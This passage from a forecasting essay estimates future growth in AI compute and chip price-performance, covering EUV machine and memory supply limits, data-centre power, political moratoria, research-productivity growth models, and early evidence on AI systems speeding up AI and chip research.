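This is a good reason not to forecast a complete stall. It is a weaker reason to expect the same rate as before, because progress in ordinary processors did slow, and computing kept its pace by moving to chips for narrower tasks. AI suited such chips unusually well, since it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and tolerates imprecise numbers. Designers have now used both properties heavily and will need to find others.

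Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because several of the gains came from short-term solutions with diminishing returns. Possible successors include chips that calculate inside or next to their memory, stacks of processors, and chips built for one particular model. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* also mentions optical chips and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's structure, but says both are still years from broad commercial use. It is also uncertain how much research each new gain will take.

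### A range for the 2030s

The comparison between the P100 and the GB300 gives a starting point for a forecast. On Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure, the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per inflation-adjusted dollar after a little over nine years, or about 47% a year. That growth has three parts:

| Source of the gain | Total gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix circuits (as on the H100) | 7.6× | 24% |
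| Extra speed at 4 bits | 1.5× | 4% |
| Everything else, including denser transistors | 3.2× | 13% |

Rising profit margins lowered the figure in the last row, so underlying progress was probably somewhat faster than 13%. But the next manufacturing processes are expected to bring smaller gains in density than those of the past decade. A rate of 10% to 15% a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the 2030s if designers find no new source of large gains.

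Chip designers will probably find some further gains. If new designs contribute half as many doublings as matrix circuits did, they add about 11% a year, and price-performance improves by about 25% a year (1.13 × 1.11). If they contribute as many, it improves by 40% a year, slightly below the Moore's law rate. It would exceed that rate for a whole decade only if new designs contributed more than matrix circuits did or chip makers cut their margins a great deal.

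A reasonable range for improvement in chip price-performance in the 2030s is 15% to 35% a year, with a central estimate of about 25%. Whole data centres would improve more slowly unless their other costs fall too. A near stall and another decade at 40% are both possible, but they look less likely than something in between.

Price-performance should improve faster before 2030, because buyers are still moving to Blackwell and Rubin chips. If it improves by 40% a year for four more years and by 25% a year for the next 21, the average is about 27% a year. That is just below the 29% limit that applies if spending on compute ends up at 10% of US GDP. If the later rate is 35% instead, the average is about 36%, and new compute would grow more slowly than Moore's law only if spending ended up at no more than about 3% of GDP.

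## Limits from chip factories, electricity and politics

Spending turns into new compute only as fast as factories can make chips and data centres can power them. In 2026 buyers wanted more chips than the factories could supply. The price of renting an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026 because customers couldn't get newer ones, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. How much such shortages slow compute growth depends on how quickly each part of the supply chain can expand.

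### From lithography machine to data centre

Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. A chip maker, usually TSMC, builds up the processors on the wafer layer by layer. Memory makers use the same machines in their own factories to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts processors and stacks of memory side by side, most often with a TSMC method called CoWoS. An operator installs the finished chips in a building with cooling and enough electricity. Extra wafers are useless without the memory to go with them, so the slowest step limits how fast computing capacity can grow.

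The main bottleneck in making AI chips has changed several times. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory were therefore limiting production, while AI chips could still have taken plenty of wafers from phones and PCs.

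TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. By March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described the packaging shortage as easing. Other companies, including Amkor and Intel, can also do this work.

The shortage then moved to wafers. All the main families of AI chips are switching to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips will take up just under 60% of that process's output this year and 86% in 2027. After that, displacing all the remaining phone and PC chips could increase the supply of AI chips by only 16%, so further growth has to come from new factories.

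A new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Reuters reports that TSMC expects capacity for its two newest processes, N2 and A16, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple that capacity. The growth starts from a small base, so TSMC's total output of advanced wafers will grow more slowly.

Suppliers have been more cautious than their customers. According to Hindustan Times, the five largest American cloud companies planned to spend three times as much in 2026 as in 2024, while about 50 makers of chips, tools, servers and cooling equipment planned to spend only 50% more. These suppliers have lived through earlier busts and don't want to be left with idle factories.

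Memory may stay scarce for longer than processors. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would meet only roughly a quarter of that demand.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is expected to remain in short supply until at least 2029, according to Hindustan Times. SK Hynix plans to start production at its first factory in Yongin, South Korea, in October 2027, and Samsung plans to open a factory there in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Both factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

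### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects EUV machines to become the tightest constraint by 2028 or 2029. In a March 2026 podcast interview, he calculated how many machines are needed to make the chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity. He based the calculation on Nvidia's Rubin chips and counted EUV passes, each of which exposes one whole wafer once.

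| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre processor wafers | 55,000 | 1.1 million (20 each) |
| 5-nanometre and memory wafers | 176,000 | about 0.9 million (about 5 each) |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Buyers could easily pay more for the machines, but ASML's production rate limits the supply.

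The same 3.5 machines can make another gigawatt's worth of chips the following year. The yearly supply depends on all the machines in use, and Patel expected about 700 by 2030. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts' worth a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by then, or about a quarter of that amount.

Patel expected ASML to go from making about 70 EUV machines a year to slightly more than 100 by the end of the decade, because the machines are hard to make and many suppliers doubted that demand would last. Each machine makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser, and only a small number of specialists at the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors that direct it. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute parts.

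That forecast already looks too low. In July, ASML (2026) announced capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. That would bring output to about 110 machines that year, two years ahead of Patel's schedule. *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, considered even these increases too small to meet demand, and the company was looking at adding perhaps a dozen more machines a year. Fouquet also denied that Zeiss was the limiting factor.

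ASML's planned 30% increases are in yearly machine sales, and the number of machines in use would grow a little more slowly. Added to Patel's figure of 250 to 300 machines, ASML's planned sales would bring the total in use to about 340 at the end of 2026, 425 a year later and 535 at the end of 2028, or roughly 25% more each year. If AI chips keep using the same share of the machines and do a third more work per watt each year, new compute would grow by about 67% a year (1.25 × 1.33). Faster machines and upgrades to old ones would add to that.

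If ASML instead stopped expanding at 110 EUV machines a year, and chip makers kept every machine running, the number in use would grow by 21% in 2029 and 15% in 2031, and the rate would keep falling. If efficiency kept improving by a third a year, growth in new compute would not fall into the intermediate range until around 2041, when the number of machines would be growing by less than 6% a year. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, this would happen in 2030, when growth in machines would drop below 18%. So a shortage of EUV machines could bring growth below the Moore's law rate fairly soon, but only if chips also improved more slowly.

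### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future with AI, uses these supply limits to project global AI power capacity. It estimates that capacity grew 3.4-fold a year in the past and grows about 2.2-fold a year today, and it projects that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. Capacity would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. An earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, on which Europe 2031 draws, projected 435 gigawatts by 2030.

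Energy efficiency improves by roughly a third a year, so 1.25 times as many gigawatts means nearly 1.7 times as much compute. This slightly overstates the compute, because old chips don't become more efficient, so the table applies the gain only to new chips. The table takes its start and end values and its first and last growth rates from Europe 2031's forecast, and fills in the values between with a smooth path that fits them.

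| Year | Gigawatts in use | Growth in gigawatts | Gigawatts added | Growth in installed compute | Growth in new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 | 66 | 2.2× | 36 | 2.6× | – |
| 2027 | 112 | 1.7× | 46 | 2.0× | 1.70× |
| 2028 | 166 | 1.48× | 54 | 1.80× | 1.56× |
| 2029 | 228 | 1.37× | 62 | 1.68× | 1.53× |
| 2030 | 297 | 1.30× | 69 | 1.60× | 1.48× |
| 2031 | 372 | 1.25× | 75 | 1.54× | 1.45× |

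In a forecast built around severe supply limits, new compute grows by 45% in 2031, only four points above the Moore's law rate of 41%, and installed compute grows by 54%. If efficiency improved by 26% a year, the lowest of Epoch AI's estimates, growth in new compute would already drop below the Moore's law rate in 2030.

Supply could also turn out higher if AI took a larger share of EUV capacity. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 36 gigawatts added in 2026 take about 40% of the EUV machines in use, and the 75 added in 2031 would take 38% of the 700 machines that Europe 2031 assumes. AI's share therefore stays roughly constant on this path. If it doubled by 2031 instead, new compute would grow about 15% a year faster on average until then. The share could not double again after that, because it would already be about 76%.

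### Data centres and electricity

Data centres take less time to build than chip factories. Patel says they take less than a year, and that Amazon has built one in eight months. This is why Patel expects chips to be a tighter limit than buildings or power. At the end of November 2026, the US had 58 gigawatts of data centres under construction and 65 in operation, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*. Developers had started building 38 gigawatts over the previous year, twice as much as the year before.

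The pace of construction is uneven. Developers started building 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second, but started another 4.6 gigawatts in October alone. Three very large sites accounted for more than a third of October's total, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

Electricity supply is harder to expand than buildings. Goldman Sachs (2026) expects US data centres to use 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, or 46% growth a year. It also expects only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. But these delays may not limit growth for long, because idle chips are so expensive. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) estimates that a finished site without power loses $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt in a year. Developers therefore secure several sites for each one they need and increasingly build their own power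 plants.

The American figures suggest that Europe 2031's path is demanding. The scenario puts a little under 70% of the world's AI capacity in the US, or about 160 gigawatts at the end of 2029 on the path above. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts 177 gigawatts of US data centres of every kind by then. AI would have to use about nine-tenths of that capacity, though the two forecasts may not count gigawatts in the same way. If Rystad Energy is right, either more of the growth happens abroad or shortages of buildings and power limit AI before a shortage of chips does.

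### Lead times and skilled workers

Larger projects take longer to finish, and Epoch AI argues that this alone will slow compute growth. It estimates how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different scales of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
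| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to commit a thousand times today's spending at once. They fund one step, see how much revenue it brings, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times postpone every later decision. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would own $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

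The delay reduces average growth from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year, which is still faster than Moore's law. This growth is measured in dollars, so if computing gets cheaper, the amount of compute would grow even faster.

The argument also assumes that investors wait for results, but so far many have not. The largest companies' capital expenditure doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and ASML's customers were already trying to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out*. Some lead times have also shrunk. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be smaller than its estimate but still expects a slowdown.

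A shortage of skilled workers could also limit compute. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that this shortage will probably keep the world's AI chips from performing more than 10^36 operations in total by 2034. That limit is very high. The 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^29 operations in a year at full speed. To reach 10^36 by the end of 2034, installed compute would have to grow almost fivefold every year, and it has lately grown 2.6-fold a year. The limit would therefore prevent some extreme scenarios but allow the present boom to continue for eight more years. Negele and colleagues also consider a large expansion of chip production plausible.

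### Limits by political choice

Voters and governments could also decide to slow the build-out. The share of Americans who support having a data centre nearby fell from 43% to 21% in a year, according to a poll cited by Morning Energy. In the November 2026 elections, limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes, with similar support in counties that had voted for Donald Trump and for Kamala Harris. State legislators introduced 445 bills on data centres and other large electricity users in 2026, up from 57 in 2024. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that only 11% of recent bills offered new or larger incentives for data centres, down from 32% in an earlier count.

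New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By December, a bill with stricter permanent rules was on its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*). New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large new projects on her first day in office. Legislators there are considering a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, and a few want an outright ban (KRWG, 2026, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*).

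Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview estimates that they hold 41% of planned US capacity. The pauses would probably affect much less than that, because most apply only to projects that still need approval. Rystad Energy estimates that such projects make up 16% of the planned capacity it expects developers to build, and that a new pause in Texas until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts. If pauses lasted another year, US capacity at the end of 2029 would be 170 gigawatts instead of 177, a loss of about three months' construction. Rystad expects developers to make up most of that loss by the end of 2030.

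Courts would almost certainly strike down permanent local bans on data centres for excluding a lawful use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), so local governments use temporary pauses instead. Rules on who pays for the grid may have a more lasting effect. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require data centres to commit to buying power for 14 years and to post up to $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral. Such rules most discourage speculative projects, many of which would never have opened anyway.

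Local opposition also has little effect on global compute while chips are the scarcest input. Europe 2031 points out that chip makers are already producing at close to full capacity, regardless of where the chips are installed. If a project loses its site in New York, its chips can go to a project in another state or country. Opposition would reduce global compute only if it spread so widely that the remaining sites couldn't take all the chips.

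National legislation could do more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill limits what companies may build, so it would reduce compute mainly by removing a reason to buy chips. Companies could still want many chips to run the systems that remained legal.

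The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but analysts expect gridlock while President Trump can veto legislation, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). But American politics could change many times over 25 years. Governments that wanted a lasting limit could also enforce it unusually effectively, because a single company makes every EUV machine.

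### Which limits could last for decades

Most of these shortages are temporary. Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2025, but the shortage was easing a year later because TSMC had invested in packaging. New memory factories open from 2027, and the first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven should be ready in 2029. High prices and full order books give manufacturers strong incentives to expand, and physical industries can grow quickly for years. Solar power capacity grew by about 50% a year from 2001 to 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*.

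Electricity could become a more lasting limit because AI already uses a noticeable share of it. Goldman Sachs expects data centres to account for 8.5% of US peak summer demand in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025. If the share kept doubling every two years, it would reach 100% by about 2034. The 370 gigawatts in Europe 2031 would be about a tenth of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity that the world now uses on average. If AI's demand then grew 25% a year, by about 2041 it would match the whole world's electricity use today.

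Over the long run, growth in AI's power capacity has to fall towards the growth rate of the electricity supply. If that supply grew by 5% a year and chips became 25% more efficient each year, compute would grow by 31% a year, well between the growth rates of the economy and Moore's law.

Over 25 years, growth at the Moore's law rate would multiply the compute added each year by 5,800. If Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu are right that today's type of transistor can become about 200 times more efficient than in 2023, roughly an 85-fold gain remains after 2026. The remaining factor of 68 would have to come from installing more gigawatts of chips each year, rising from 36 in 2026 to about 2,450. If chips last four years, the AI chips in use would then draw about 9,800 gigawatts, nearly three times the world's present electricity consumption.

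Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, so physics would allow compute to grow at the Moore's law rate for 25 years. But AI's power capacity would have to grow by about 22% a year throughout that period, long after AI had become the world's largest user of electricity. Slower growth in power capacity seems more likely, which would put average compute growth below the Moore's law rate even if chip factories expanded without difficulty.

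This conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency limit. If new kinds of hardware allowed efficiency to improve 2,000-fold instead of 200-fold, about 980 gigawatts would be enough to match Moore's law for 25 years. That is less than three times what Europe 2031 projects for 2031.

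## Research effort and the future pace of hardware progress

Engineers would have to invent any hardware that raises the efficiency limit, and improving chips has taken more and more engineers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The strongest theoretical case for an intermediate rate is based on this trend. If steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce, progress should slow once that workforce can grow only about as fast as the economy.

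### What the 18-fold figure measures

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by research effort. They assume density grew at a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, the continuous rate for a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, or about 7% a year, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level. Productivity halved roughly every ten years, and each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before.

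Research effort here is the total research spending of Intel and other makers of chips and chip-making equipment, divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. This is roughly the number of researchers those companies could afford to employ.

### From research effort to a growth rate

Economists describe this pattern with a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives progress in such a model, but the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the model takes as given:

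growth rate of A = α × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or operations per dollar.
- E is research effort.
- α is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.

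For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. If effort grows at a rate g_E and the technology at a rate g_A, then E^λ rises at λ × g_E while A^(−β) falls at β × g_A. These two have to cancel out, which gives:

g_A = (λ / β) × g_E

The long-run rate of progress is therefore proportional to the growth rate of research effort, not to its level. In the chip industry, research effort grew about 7% a year while progress averaged about 35% a year, so λ / β is about 5. If effort grew by only 3% a year, progress would eventually slow to about 15% a year in continuous terms, or 16% compounded annually. If spending on chips also grew by 3% a year, new compute would grow by nearly 20% a year, in the middle of the intermediate range.

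This calculation assumes that a ratio measured on transistors also applies to price-performance. That is a strong assumption, though the price-performance of AI chips has improved at broadly similar rates.

### Why the slowdown would take decades

The 16% figure is a long-run rate that hardware would not reach within 25 years. When research effort starts growing more slowly, the existing researchers keep working, so progress slows only as further improvements get harder. This takes a long time because each doubling needs just 14% more research than the last.

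The table shows the path for several growth rates of effort, starting from progress at the Moore's law rate and assuming λ = 1.

| Growth in effort per year | Progress after 10 years | Progress after 25 years | 25-year average | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 14% | 23% | 0% |
| 1% | 25% | 17% | 25% | 5% |
| 3% | 30% | 23% | 29% | 16% |
| 7% | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 10% | 53% | 61% | 53% | 63% |

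If research effort grows by 3% a year, price-performance improves by an average of 29% a year over 25 years, almost twice the long-run rate. If spending also grows by 3% a year, new compute grows by 33% a year. That is still slower than Moore's law, but much closer to it than the 20% estimate.

The path also depends on λ itself, but steady historical growth lets us estimate only the ratio λ / β. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and β is also halved, hardware progress slows more gradually and averages 34% a year, which gives compute growth of 38% a year.

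### How reliable the ratio is

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short response to research by Bloom and colleagues, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first (the post uses this figure instead of 18) but adds 32 million times as much density. By that measure, researchers have become over a million times more productive.

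The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it makes little difference to a forecast of percentage growth, which needs only the relation between growth in effort and growth in density. Using a 25-fold rise in effort instead of an 18-fold one barely changes that relation. Effort then grew by almost 8% a year instead of 7%, so 3% growth in effort gives long-run progress of 15% a year instead of 16%.

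The choice of technology matters more. Bloom and colleagues assume a doubling every two years, but transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years between Intel's 4004 and Nvidia's H100. That lowers the ratio from 5 to a little under 4. TSMC's planned processes raise density by only about 7% a year, so if research effort is still growing at its historical 7%, the ratio for density alone has dropped to about 1. Using a ratio of 5 therefore means assuming that designers will keep finding other gains as large as those from matrix circuits.

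Bloom and colleagues measure research by its cost, but their spending totals include work on products that have little to do with density and leave out what universities and customers contribute. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on other goals, research productivity fell by less than 18-fold. The blog Nintil notes that Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

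Measuring effort as spending divided by wages also reveals a weakness in the worked example. If chip companies raise research spending in line with an economy growing by 3% a year, and researchers' pay rises by 2%, the number of researchers grows by only 1%. Price-performance then improves by an average of 25% a year over 25 years, and by 5% a year in the long run. If spending on chips grows by 3% a year, compute grows by 28% and 8% a year respectively. Effort can grow by 3% a year only if research takes a growing share of output or chip companies hire in countries where researchers cost less. China's attempt to build its own chip industry adds many researchers, but much of their work repeats what TSMC and ASML can already do.

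### What AI profits could add

For now, research effort at some chip companies is growing much faster than 3% a year. Nvidia reported spending $7.3 billion on research in its 2023 financial year and $12.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, a rise of 33% a year. The industry's total has grown more slowly, but the AI boom is clearly paying for a lot of extra research.

If research effort grows by 15% a year for five years and by 3% a year after that, price-performance improves by about 40% a year on average over the 25 years, instead of 29%. New compute then grows by 45% a year, faster than Moore's law. The five years of faster growth have a large effect because the additional researchers keep working for the next twenty.

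If a crash forced companies to lay off the extra researchers, and effort returned to the path it would have followed without the boom, the average would be only 30%. A plateau in chip sales might let companies keep their larger research departments, but a collapse like the one in telecoms after 2000 probably would not.

### Physical limits and the model

In the equation, A can grow forever given enough researchers, but no real chip technology can improve without limit. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, addresses this by combining diminishing returns to hardware research with an estimate of the maximum efficiency of CMOS processors.

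Adding a limit on energy efficiency lowers the forecast considerably. If research effort grows by 3% a year, price-performance rises about 630-fold in 25 years without the limit, but today's type of transistor may have only an 85-fold gain in energy efficiency left. If price-performance keeps rising in step with efficiency, it reaches the limit in about 16 years. Spread over the full 25 years, an 85-fold gain averages 19% a year, and new compute would grow by 23% a year.

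More research can't raise the limit on chips' energy efficiency unless it produces a different kind of hardware. Otherwise, it would only bring chips to that limit sooner. Lower profit margins or cheaper manufacturing could still cut the price of computing after efficiency stopped improving, so price-performance is less strictly limited than energy efficiency.

### When AI systems do the research

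So far these calculations assume that research effort comes from people, whose numbers grow slowly. AI systems that can do the same work would change this, because their number can grow as fast as the computing power that runs them. For example, suppose chip companies have 100 human researchers, a number that grows 3% a year, and AI systems that do the work of one more. If the AI workforce grows as fast as new compute has recently, it will grow 2.5-fold a year.

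| Year | Human researchers | AI equivalents | Growth in total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 2 | 106 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 109 | 15.6 | 11% |
| 4 | 113 | 39.1 | 21% |
| 5 | 116 | 97.7 | 41% |

By year 3, effort is growing faster than the 7% a year that sustained Moore's law, although people still do seven-eighths of the work. By year 5, total effort has slightly more than doubled. If λ = 1, this doubles the pace of progress, so hardware that had been improving by 25% a year would improve by about 56% (1.25² = 1.56). That gain would shrink as the problems got harder.

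The example assumes that AI systems can replace researchers in every task. They will more likely be good at some tasks and poor at others. A common way to represent this is:

effort = (human researchers)^(1−a) × (AI researchers)^a

If a, the weight of AI in research, is 0.1, a 10% increase in the number of AI researchers raises total effort by about 1%.

Better chips can now speed up research by running more AI researchers. Suppose AI software doesn't improve, research gets a fixed share of compute, and human researchers and spending on compute both grow by 3% a year. Long-run progress, in continuous terms, is then 15% / (1 − 5a), where a is the weight of AI researchers in research effort. With a = 0 this is the earlier 15%. It doubles to 30% at a = 0.1 and reaches the Moore's law rate at about a = 0.11. At a = 0.2 the denominator is zero, so progress has no steady rate and speeds up until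 something outside the model, such as a physical limit, stops it.

The threshold is low because the ratio is 5, meaning chip technology has responded strongly to extra research. This ratio produces the intermediate rate when research depends on people, but it also means that even a modest research contribution from AI would raise that rate substantially.

However, a constant weight is optimistic about AI, since it lets a huge number of AI researchers make up for a shortage of human ones. If even a few essential tasks need human researchers or laboratory time, those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model both split hardware and software research into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as effective compute grows. The result depends heavily on when AI can do the last, hardest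 tasks.

### Whether AI is already speeding up research

There is far more evidence about the use of AI in AI research than in chip research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no speed-up") describes an assessment that drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. It also reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and that the share of code changes engineers handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, with the other 88% still needing human work.

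DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is only about half a year of data after that date, too little to rule out a real speed-up of 30%, which would be large. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

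By late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive. He told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, had sped up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he planned to keep human oversight of the process.

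Both accounts may be right, since Google released its Neon model in November, after the safety report, and AI's contribution may have grown in between. But the October finding came with measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was an executive explaining his own company's success. Alphabet also planned to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, so it is hard to separate AI's contribution from the effect of more computing power.

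Google's leaders disagree mostly about how close full automation is. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "treadmill" of self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai thought the end state was still far off. Most of the researchers whom the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed, including some at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected self-improvement to emerge within 3 to 12 months. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals.

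OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so the agents raise research effort by two-thirds. The answers are opinions, not measurements of output, and they concern software. But if chip engineers gained as much over five years, and their number grew by 3% a year, research effort would grow by 14% a year, close to the rate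 during the boom in the earlier example.

### From software to chip factories

There is less direct evidence of AI in chip design. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, has contributed to hardware design, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* ("Google DeepMind says AI is starting to accelerate the development of other AI"). Its best-documented result is in software, a 23% speedup of one of the matrix-multiplication routines used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by about 1%. At the Moore's law rate, hardware improves by 1% in about ten days. Google has also used an earlier system, AlphaChip, to arrange circuits on several generations of its TPUs, though other researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are than those of existing methods.

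Progress in software may not carry over to chip factories, where experiments take longer and can depend on outside suppliers. An AI agent can change a program, run it and check the result within hours, on computers the company already has. To test a new manufacturing step, engineers have to process real wafers, and an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory. They may also need a new machine or chemical that a supplier must first develop.

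Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to develop, of which engineers spend 10 on design and analysis and 14 on making and testing silicon. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the project would still take 15 months, so development would be only 1.6 times as fast. Even if design took no time, development would be 1.7 times as fast. AI could help more by reducing the number of rounds of test chips, either by choosing better experiments or by simulating the factory accurately enough to replace some rounds.

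New designs also take time to reach data centres. According to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Pichai said in October that Google's current computing power reflected decisions he had made in 2024. Such a delay postpones the effect of faster research without permanently lowering the growth rate, but two or three years is a long time at the pace of software progress. AI Futures Project's model covers only software research. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, acknowledges that hardware research and production have longer lead times, but thinks a year of automating them might make a substantial difference.

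AI will probably speed up chip design before fabrication. The central forecast for the 2030s is that price-performance will improve by 25% a year, with about 11% coming from new designs and 13% from denser transistors and other sources. If AI doubled the pace of design progress but didn't affect the other sources, price-performance would improve by about 39% a year (1.11² × 1.13 = 1.39). If spending also grew by 3% a year, new compute would grow by 43% a year, just above the Moore's law rate.

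## Whether world output will grow faster than three percent

AI that could do the work of chip engineers could probably do many other jobs too, and the whole economy might then grow faster. The LessWrong reader's forecast was about civilisation as a whole. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, only half a percentage point above the bottom of the intermediate range. It is harder to say whether growth will rise well into the range, to between 5% and 20%, and stay there for decades.

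### How growth sped up and then steadied

David Roodman's study of long-run growth for Coefficient Giving begins in 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people each produced roughly $400 worth of goods a year (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total. By 2019 world output was $73.6 trillion. Growth averaged only 0.09% a year over that period, and nearly all of the increase came late.

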